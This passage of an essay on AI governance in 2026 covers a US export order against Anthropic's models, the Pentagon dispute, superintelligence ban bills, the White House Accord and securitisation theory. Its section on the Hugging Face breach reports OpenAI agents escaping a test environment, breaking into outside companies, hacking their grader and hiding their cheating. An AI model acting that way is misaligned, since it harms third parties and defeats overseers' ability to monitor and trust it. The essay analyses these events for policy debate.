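| Supply-chain-risk designation | Laws on government purchasing | Keep a supplier out of government systems |
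| "Is informed" letter | Export control law | Require a licence, with penalties for disobedience |

Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements under President Biden. Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

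CEPA, a think tank, complained that the government had disabled a model it had already reviewed and cleared, though "cleared" overstates the review, because the testers had no authority to approve or reject anything. Still, CEPA identified the problem with these agreements. Hoefer points out that no published standard linked a finding to a consequence, so a company could cooperate with every test and still not know what would get its model restricted.

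President Trump's executive order of 2 June invited companies to give the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic launched Fable a week later, too soon for a full 30-day review. Federal agencies were still working on a formal process, due in August, for assessing what models could do in cyberattacks.

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relented, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government had asked for the limit, which made the voluntary system look less voluntary. Sam Altman wrote that the arrangement "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", but his company complied without receiving a letter. Transformer had already concluded in June that companies now needed permission to release a frontier model.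 That was premature as a statement of law, but OpenAI acted much as if it were true.

### The Pentagon and the "supply chain risk"

Anthropic was already fighting the government in two courts when Lutnick's letter arrived. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

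On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that he threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, meaning that it might sabotage or tamper with technology the government relied on. He said he might instead declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

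Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump wrote on social media that the company was putting "our National Security in JEOPARDY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. In early March Anthropic received two letters confirming its designation as a supply chain risk, each under a different statute, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, and it challenged each letter in a different court.

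In August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and called the government's measures "illegal and baseless". It found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had shown no urgency that justified acting before hearing its side. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The Pentagon had continued to negotiate a contract with Anthropic despite the claim that it was a saboteur.

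A month later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other statute. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude. They pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that the two sides had argued over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation already under way. They concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed. The statute normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond before it is excluded, but an agency head can postpone both by citing an "urgent national security interest". The two judges found that a hearing afterwards was enough.

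The appeals court has the stronger argument on one point, because an army has good reason to avoid software that may refuse an order. But that is a reason to choose another supplier, which the California court agreed the Pentagon was free to do. The California court objected to the much broader punishment. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

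The quarrel made it hard for outsiders to trust the stated reasons for the June order. Hegseth celebrated it as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. But the restrictions on GPT-5.6 suggest that officials were worried about hacking in general, and officials lifted the June order within weeks, which would be odd if they had mainly wanted to punish Anthropic. They may have had both motives.

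### A security measure without a speech

The Pentagon dispute fits the Copenhagen School's account of securitisation fairly well. The president publicly declared a threat to the nation and demanded immediate action, and two courts, as later audiences, disagreed about whether to accept his claim. The export order fits much less well. Lutnick issued it in a confidential letter, and the public learned of it from the company he had restricted. Sacks and the unnamed official explained it only afterwards. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons on 30 June, the day Lutnick lifted the controls.

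Alarm about AI and cyberattacks had been growing in Washington for months, and the president's technology advisers were already worried about Mythos, so the officials whose cooperation Lutnick needed probably needed little persuading. A defender of the speech-act account could treat these officials as the audience. But if the people who carry out a measure count as its audience, almost any government decision will pass the test of audience acceptance, and acceptance no longer explains much.

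Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde offer a better answer in their 1998 book, where they accept that securitisation can become institutionalised when a type of threat keeps returning. Officials then no longer need to argue for urgency each time, because everyone takes it for granted. The military is their main example, and export control is a similar case. Congress decided long ago that keeping sensitive technology from hostile armies was a matter of security, and it gave officials tools to act fast and in private. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the general federal law on public comment and judicial review.

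On this reading, Congress was the enabling audience and gave its consent in 2018, but it is unclear what it consented to. Legislators who wanted to keep chip designs from the Chinese army had not obviously agreed that a minister could cut off a commercial chatbot for the whole world. Whether Congress accepted this use of the power is therefore much the same question as whether the statute allows it, and Legion's lawsuit ended before a judge could rule on that.

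The other theories fit this case more easily. Floyd requires only that an official change course and cite a threat as the justification, which Lutnick did. Bigo would look at the licence application, the annex of approved organisations and the bureau that handles both. He observed that methods designed for one security problem spread to others, and here a method for stopping chip shipments spread to an online service. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the same shift as an expansion from transfers of technology to its mere use.

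Bigo's emphasis on routine can also mislead, because this use of the tool was exceptional in most of the ways that matter. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the order took effect, the stated reasons were thin, and there was no end date. The order was also severe while it lasted, though it did not affect Anthropic's older models. Authority went mainly to the commerce secretary, who could decide which organisations counted as trusted and change his mind later.

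Outside audiences may have mattered more to how the order ended. Cybersecurity experts wrote to the government to urge a reversal, members of Congress asked questions and a customer sued. The administration also had to consider that a long ban might weaken confidence in the American AI industry. Lutnick credited the safeguards agreed with Anthropic, so none of this proves that pressure ended the order. But it suggests that a government can impose an order before winning acceptance and still need some acceptance to keep it in place, especially when the order affects millions of its own citizens.

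### Does the order show that a moratorium is possible?

Some campaigners for an end to AI development welcomed the order. Krueger (2026) argued in *Trump’s Anthropic Action Proves International AI Moratorium Is Possible* that the export controls are a sign that a global halt is possible.

Governments can evidently act against frontier AI companies when they want to. After the open letter of 2023, a common and reasonable objection was that no American official had the authority to order a pause. In 2026 a single official found a way to take a leading company's best models off the market in an evening, and the company obeyed under protest. His administration had spent a year arguing that regulation would hand the lead to China. OpenAI then held back its own model when the government asked.

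But Lutnick stopped people from using two models, whereas a moratorium on development would have to stop companies from training new ones. His order did not prevent Anthropic's American staff from building a successor. It is also unusually easy to check that a public service has been shut down, because anyone can try to log in. A company can train a model in a data centre without outsiders noticing, so a moratorium would need inspectors or a way to track chips and electricity.

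The word "international" is harder still to justify. The order had effects abroad only because foreigners used an American company's service. It did not bind any Chinese laboratory, and it could not have recalled a model whose weights people had already downloaded. Its purpose was also nearly the opposite of a moratorium's. Lutnick wanted to keep an American advantage from rivals, while a global halt would require those rivals to believe that the United States was giving up that advantage. Sears's history of failed attempts at shared restraint suggests that convincing them is the difficult part.

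Krueger's claim is therefore right about one government's power over companies within its reach, but too optimistic beyond that. If the US and China agreed on a pause, the US government could probably stop public access to American companies' models within a day. But convincing China that no American lab was still training a larger model in private would require inspections like those in nuclear treaties, which an export letter cannot provide.

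## The September 2026 alarm: ban bills, calls for a slowdown and a voluntary accord

In September 2026, less than three months after the US government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, the heads of the leading American AI companies called for slower progress. That month, legislators in Washington and London proposed to ban superintelligence and imprison anyone who built it. The US government responded with a voluntary accord, signed by six companies, that contains no penalties.

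### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. More than a thousand of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find answers that would improve their scores. They also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents had coordinated by exchanging tens of thousands of messages on a shared message board. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

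Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was minimal. Researchers worried more about how the agents had behaved. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the agents acknowledged in their messages that they were violating their instructions, and that they tried to hide their cheating. They also attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Sanders's office quotes dramatic messages such as "We should obey collective". These messages are weaker evidence than the agents' actions, because a language model can easily imitate science fiction.

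On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical account of the hacking, and METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the dangers of AI, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had asked the two non-profits to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their analysis is a good guide to what the agents did but not to what managers knew beforehand. In late September *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

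Sam Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its model training. OpenAI and Meta had said in 2025 that they would halt development of systems they could not make safe, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders's office complained that no company had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. The complaint is slightly unfair to OpenAI, given its pause, but the company released a new model, Astra, on 3 September.

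### Employees and chief executives ask to slow down

By the end of July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic. Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over much of the work of designing and training their successors. Each generation could then speed up work on the next, until people could no longer understand or control the results.

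The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, not that anyone use those tools yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Some signatories were blunter in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the feedback loop to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow down.

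Warnings about AI intensified in September. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the warning, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Even from experts like these two, a date for human extinction is a guess, because there are no earlier cases to learn from.

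Around the weekend of 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling on companies to slow the improvement of AI models. His first reason was that AI's growing role in building its successors had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet by infecting computers on a huge scale, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

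Amodei proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
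- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He added that some agreements between companies would need government support because they were "legally challenging". He was probably referring to competition law, which restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products.

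Amodei still thought the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would have made little sense. He argued that its supporters could not have done much with the extra time, because the models of that period were too weak to show the dangers researchers wanted to study. This is partly fair, since researchers can learn more about deception from a model that deceives people than from one that cannot. But the safety protocols and regulators that the letter proposed would have been useful in 2026.

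Within a day, leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing because of safety concerns, and shares in AI companies fell. On 23 September technology chief executives also urged the United Nations to act (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The UN is a natural place to discuss a danger to all humanity, but it has little power to stop one because its General Assembly cannot bind companies, and the United States and China can each veto binding Security Council decisions.

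### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders, who had introduced the data centre bill in March, announced a much more direct measure with Representative Greg Casar of Texas on 3 September. They unveiled the bill on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a temporary pause on "advanced AI development". The pause would last until a new federal regulator was running with clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

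This conditional moratorium is much easier to end than the one in the data centre bill, which would last until Congress passed laws on jobs, wealth and the climate. But it gives the executive a lot of control. A president who opposed the regulator could prolong the pause by leaving the regulator unstaffed, while one who wanted AI development to resume could have it write weak rules quickly.

The regulator would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. It would monitor frontier models from development onwards and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown commands or hacking without permission. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Destroying one would be feasible only while nobody had published its weights.

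Companies that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means being dissolved or losing the right to do business. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The penalties also cover attempts, and they apply to the temporary pause as well as the permanent ban, so an engineer who continued an ordinary training run during the pause could in theory face the same maximum sentence as someone who built a superintelligence.

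Like the data centre bill, this one is a securitising move made through ordinary legislation. Casar complained that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, thought the bill unlikely to win much support in a Republican Congress under a president who favoured rapid AI development. The coming Democratic majorities improve its chances of a hearing, though the president could still veto it.

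### Would the ban cover existing models?

Writers on AI normally use "superintelligence" for AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. The American bill sets a much lower threshold, covering any system that shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Whether existing models qualify depends on how a court would interpret several vague words.

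| What the wording leaves open | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Whose performance is the standard? | An average adult's | The best experts' |
| How broad is a broad range? | Many kinds of office and school work | Nearly all mental work |
| How must the model show its ability? | By passing tests | By working well for long periods without help |
| Are the best models of 2026 banned? | Yes | Probably not yet |

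The loose reading is closer to the text, because a model that writes, translates, programs and answers medical questions as well as an ordinary adult matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI about as capable as people across most mental work, which is almost exactly what "match" describes. The strict reading might not protect companies for long either. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote in July that laboratories were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

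If the loose reading is right, the Act would make it a crime to run chatbots that hundreds of millions of people already use. The sponsors probably did not intend this. Their press release refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", and they included a separate, temporary pause for advanced AI, which would be largely unnecessary if the permanent ban already covered the most advanced models. But a bill with 20-year sentences should be clear without readers having to guess what the sponsors meant. The sponsors could fix much of the problem by replacing "match or exceed" with a phrase such as "greatly exceed the best human experts in nearly all domains".

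The bill's alternative definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This describes the danger better than a comparison with human performance. But nobody can safely test whether a model could overthrow a government, and "undermining" is broad enough to include a program that spreads propaganda.

### The British bill

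On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in the British parliament to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Its published draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence.

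Probably no existing model fits that definition. But the draft also restricts what it calls precursors, and those restrictions would affect work companies are already doing. Suppliers of computing power would have to keep a register of their customers and tell the government how they divided their capacity. Ministers would have to list four abilities as warning signs: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Developers would have to take precautions against significant improvements in any of them.

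Deliberately trying to improve one of these abilities could count as facilitating the development of superintelligence, an offence punishable by up to life in prison. Reckless work could also count. If a developer's activities had materially improved one of the abilities, a court would presume that a substantial risk had existed. New general-purpose models are often better at finding software flaws than their predecessors, so an ordinary release could trigger this presumption, though the company could still argue that it had weighed the risk properly. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and courts would have to order the destruction of most forfeited models and equipment.

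The draft also makes it an offence to pursue automated AI research, in which AI does a substantial part of the work without a person approving each main stage. The maximum sentence is again life imprisonment. This ban would probably be the most important provision in practice, because it addresses the feedback loop that the companies' employees had warned about in July.

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, signed by many scientists and public figures, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. In a year, campaigners had moved from demanding a conditional ban to supporting bills with criminal penalties.

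| | 2025 statement | US bill | British draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | AI that can damage national security by overcoming the state's own authorities |
| Other work it would stop | None | Advanced AI development, temporarily | Automated AI research and deliberate improvement of dangerous abilities |
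| Longest prison term | None | 20 years | Life |

The statement's definition is the clearest of the three about which systems it does not cover, since no 2025 model came close to meeting it. Its weakness is that a company would only know it had broken the rule after building the system. The British draft addresses this by relying on earlier signs, but it also covers much ordinary research.

Sobel presented superintelligence mainly as a danger to the nation. He told Parliament it would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and urged MPs to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. In an article for PoliticsHome, he asked the government to treat it as a national security priority. Six days after introducing the bill, he spoke as chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights in its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*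 (2026), calling for a single AI regulator and proportionate rules aimed at the greatest risks. He framed superintelligence, which does not yet exist, as a threat, but used risk framing for AI systems that already make decisions about people.

More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September to support the ban. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. The government refused to back the bill, though it was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills from backbenchers rarely become law without government support. In late September a minister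 repeated in a published answer that existing regulators should supervise most AI at the point of use (UK Parliament, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

By the end of November, Burnham sounded more worried. He read MPs part of a letter from the AI Security Institute, which ministers had set up in 2023 without any power to block a release. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development, though how far it would go was highly uncertain. The prime minister wanted the day to mark "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

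### Is superintelligence like a nuclear weapon?

Sanders and Casar say the prison terms they propose are similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Sobel also makes the comparison in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, saying that uncontrolled superintelligence could do as much harm as a nuclear strike. Governments prosecute people for building an atomic bomb without waiting for them to use it, because the harm would be enormous and irreversible. If superintelligence is as dangerous, the same reasoning supports making it a crime to build it, whether or not it has hurt anyone.

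Nuclear bombs also need materials that can be tracked, and inspectors monitor enriched uranium and plutonium. The most advanced AI models need huge numbers of specialised chips, and the British draft's register of computing customers could similarly show who has enough for a very large training run. But chips also run search engines and weather forecasts, so having them is much weaker evidence of purpose than having weapons-grade uranium.

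The comparison with nuclear weapons is a poor basis for criminal law. Physicists know what a nuclear weapon is and nobody builds one by accident, but AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a company might exceed a legal limit unintentionally. The British draft accounts for this with a test of whether the developer acted intentionally or recklessly. Intent matters a great deal when the penalty is 20 years in prison, as it is in the American bill, but the summary of that bill does not mention it.

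AI also has many more peaceful uses than a bomb, so most of it is more like nuclear power, which governments license and inspect. The pause in the American bill follows that model, since development could resume once a regulator had rules in place. The comparison with weapons fits only the permanent ban, and only if legislators can distinguish superintelligence from the useful systems that come just before it.

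The analogy with nuclear weapons also fails because ControlAI's ban would bind the British state as well as companies, whereas governments that forbid private citizens to build nuclear weapons have often kept their own. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control, so all of them could in principle accept a ban. States never had that shared interest in banning nuclear weapons, because those that owned them could control them and used them to deter enemies.

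This is the best argument that a superintelligence ban could succeed where the Baruch Plan failed, but it depends on governments believing that superintelligence is uncontrollable. A government that expected to control superintelligence would see it as the greatest military prize in history and have a strong reason to cheat on the ban.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

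1. Controls inside the company monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

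The arrangement resembles the way banks manage risk, and it responds to the summer's failures. By then Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. A working monitoring system should catch an escape in less than two weeks. The accord also goes further than the promises companies made to the White House in July 2023, because it involves the board and requires someone to review the checkers' work.

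The accord creates no legal duty, and a company that ignores it faces no fine. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". A Senate bill to make reviews of frontier models mandatory failed to advance.

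On the same day, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and he asked Congress to put the new term into law. The order doesn't change any rules for companies, but it makes the debate over a ban harder to follow. Sanders uses the word for a machine beyond human control, while the government now uses it for all AI, which would include a program that sorts government mail. If Congress carelessly adopted the president's term, a law against "superintelligence" might seem to forbid all AI.

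The administration added deadlines on 3 December. The six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadlines make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they do not ensure that the auditor has enough access. Their order is also awkward, because companies must choose auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due.

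Some companies had gone further on their own. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made agreements with four outside groups in November. These arrangements let outsiders see more than the accord requires, but the companies can also end them.

### OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how to measure a limit

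On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

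A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word (or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next word. For a passage of *N* words, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to five. A lower number means better prediction, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity that no model may go below without proven safeguards.

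Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that companies can calculate with little computation at any point in training. It also tends to fall as models become larger and more capable. Regulators could set a threshold without arguing about whether a model is "intelligent".

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but he criticised the measure in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily manipulate it. He also thought it would push them towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. This can make a model much better at writing software or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

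Kaplan's last objection is the most serious. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to raise a score, and a rule that encouraged companies to rely more on training by reward could make such behaviour more common. Perplexity might still be useful if combined with tests of specific dangerous abilities and a record of computing power, which would make it harder to manipulate. The two companies did not agree on a measure, so there was no limit that anyone could enforce.

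### Why the alarm produced promises

Some critics think the speakers were never entirely serious. In January, Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, a review of an earlier Amodei essay, that such warnings also suited Anthropic, which markets itself as the careful company. Others see talk of doom as advertising because it implies that the product is very powerful. Outside experts had also doubted Anthropic's earlier claim that AI might soon build its own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

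Self-interest is a poor explanation for the alarm as a whole. After the warnings, share prices fell and OpenAI's listing was delayed, and many of the employees who signed in July probably owned shares that a slowdown would hurt. Self-interest better explains what the companies asked for. Amodei wanted a coordinated strategy that would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". No chief executive offered to stop alone, and the first step of Amodei's plan, letting in outside evaluators, allows a company to keep training.

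Dependence on AI also made a halt expensive for everyone else. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of US GDP in 2027, so a sudden stop might damage the whole economy. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A government has good reason to hesitate before stopping an industry that large. But audits and incident reports cost little by comparison, so economic dependence cannot explain why they remained voluntary.

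As in 2023, rivalry explains why no company slowed down first. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better commercially by continuing, whatever the others do. An outside authority can solve the problem by making them all slow down together, and the employees asked Washington in their statement to help create the means to do this. But the administration saw a slowdown as a danger. The Treasury answered, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In securitisation terms, the administration was the audience for one threat claim and replied with another, in which the referent object was America's lead.

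As in the dispute over state laws, fear of China is a better argument against a unilateral halt than against lighter rules such as mandatory audits. Auditing OpenAI would not give China the lead, and a better-contained agent might be harder for a foreign intelligence service to exploit.

The government's own preference therefore best explains the form the response took. Its June directive to Anthropic had shown that it could coerce a leading company within hours. In September it chose partnership, partly because Trump regards American dominance in AI as central to his legacy and did not want to "stifle" the technology. The companies made this choice easier by asking mostly for coordination and evaluators, which the accord provided in a loose form. The legislators who demanded a ban did not have the votes to pass one.

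The British case suggests that the president's views do not fully explain the American refusal of a ban. Burnham, who leads a Labour government, also refused one and relied on existing regulators. Governments of different kinds seem to accept that the danger is serious but doubt that anyone can define superintelligence well enough to outlaw it, or that other countries would follow. The White House had less excuse for leaving the audits voluntary, because an outside audit requirement does not depend on a definition of superintelligence or on China's consent.

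## When exceptional measures are justified and how they can be limited

The US government cut off two AI models overnight in June 2026, and in September it settled for voluntary promises in the White House Accord. To judge whether either response was right, we need a view on when a threat justifies measures outside ordinary politics. Most securitisation scholars study how people treat dangers without saying how they should. Rita Floyd, however, has developed a theory of when securitisation is morally right.

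### Floyd's Just Securitization Theory

Floyd modelled her theory on the just war tradition, in which philosophers ask when a state may go to war, how it may fight and when it must stop. In this part of her work she contrasts securitisation with ordinary policy, so the word covers only exceptional measures. Officials may begin securitisation if they meet these conditions:

- Just cause: a real threat endangers the survival of something that deserves protection because people's basic needs, such as health and autonomy, depend on it.
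- Right intention: the officials sincerely want to deal with that threat.
- Proportionality: they expect the measures to do more good than harm.
- Prospects of success: they expect the measures to work better than less harmful alternatives, including ordinary policy and a deliberate choice to do nothing.

Officials must then choose measures that fit the threat and do as little harm as possible, and they must end the emergency once the threat has passed.

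Securitisation is permissible when the conditions are met, but officials may still decide against it. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd argues that it becomes obligatory only as a last resort, after officials have tried less harmful options at least once without success. The obligation depends on the available evidence, not on what officials believe.

One objection to this gap between "may" and "must" is that it seems odd to call emergency measures optional if they are the best way to stop a grave threat. Floyd replies that there is moral value in people choosing freely to do good, and that a prediction alone is too weak a reason to take that choice away. Officials can be sure that milder measures fail only after trying them. Trying ordinary measures first may also shrink the threat, which matters because a state facing ten threats might have the staff and money to treat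 only five as emergencies.

The appeal to free choice is the weaker part of this reply, because a minister deciding whether to protect the public is not like a private person deciding whether to give to charity. Floyd answers that the minister has a duty to protect people all along, but at first only by ordinary means. Her point about evidence is more convincing, because emergency measures often infringe civil liberties that the state also has a duty to uphold. A government should therefore be fairly certain before anyone tells it that it must use them.

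### An official with 48 hours

Suppose an official learns on Monday that a recently released model may help people make a deadly virus. A tester has found a way around the model's safeguards, and somebody has threatened to publish the method on Wednesday. The official can order the company to withdraw the model without holding a hearing first.

Thousands of lives are clearly worth protecting, but the official knows only that the model *may* enable mass harm. Floyd draws on philosophers of self-defence who judge people by the evidence they had at the time. On that view, an official who acts on good evidence and turns out to be mistaken has still acted permissibly. But Floyd sets no minimum probability, so it is unclear how good the evidence must be.

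The same gap makes proportionality hard to judge. Experts could disagree in good faith about whether the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people is one in 100 or one in 100,000. At one in 100, the expected loss is 100 lives. At one in 100,000, it is a tenth of a life, and cutting off hospitals and security teams that rely on the model might do more harm than it prevents on average.

The order's prospects of success depend on how the company released the model. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can switch it off within hours. If people have already downloaded the weights, the order will achieve almost nothing, and the official should spend the two days warning laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. The order would also achieve little if three other public models could give the same help.

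The official may sincerely want to prevent an attack and also want to punish a company that has annoyed the government, and nobody can separate these motives in 48 hours.

Whether the official *must* act depends on the alternatives. The obvious one is to phone the company and ask it to fix the flaw. If the company refuses, the milder option has failed, but it might instead dispute the evidence or promise a fix for Thursday. Floyd accepts that officials can skip the alternatives when it is plainly too late for them, as when a government under ballistic missile attack has no time for diplomacy. That exception does not apply on Monday, when there is time for a phone call, but it might by Tuesday night.

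Floyd does not claim to provide a blueprint for every case, and here the criteria leave the official to judge the probability, the motives and how much effort alternatives deserve. A brief order is easier to justify under these criteria than an open-ended one. Withdrawing a model for two days does far less harm than withdrawing it indefinitely, so it can be proportionate on much weaker evidence.

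### The case against emergency treatment

Ole Wæver, who wanted governments to treat very few issues as emergencies, later described three ways to desecuritise an issue. People can avoid talking about it as a security matter in the first place, respond to it without provoking a spiral of countermeasures, or return it to normal politics. For AI, a government might treat a dangerous chatbot as a faulty product, tell rival states about accidents before they suspect an attack, or replace an urgent order with a statute.

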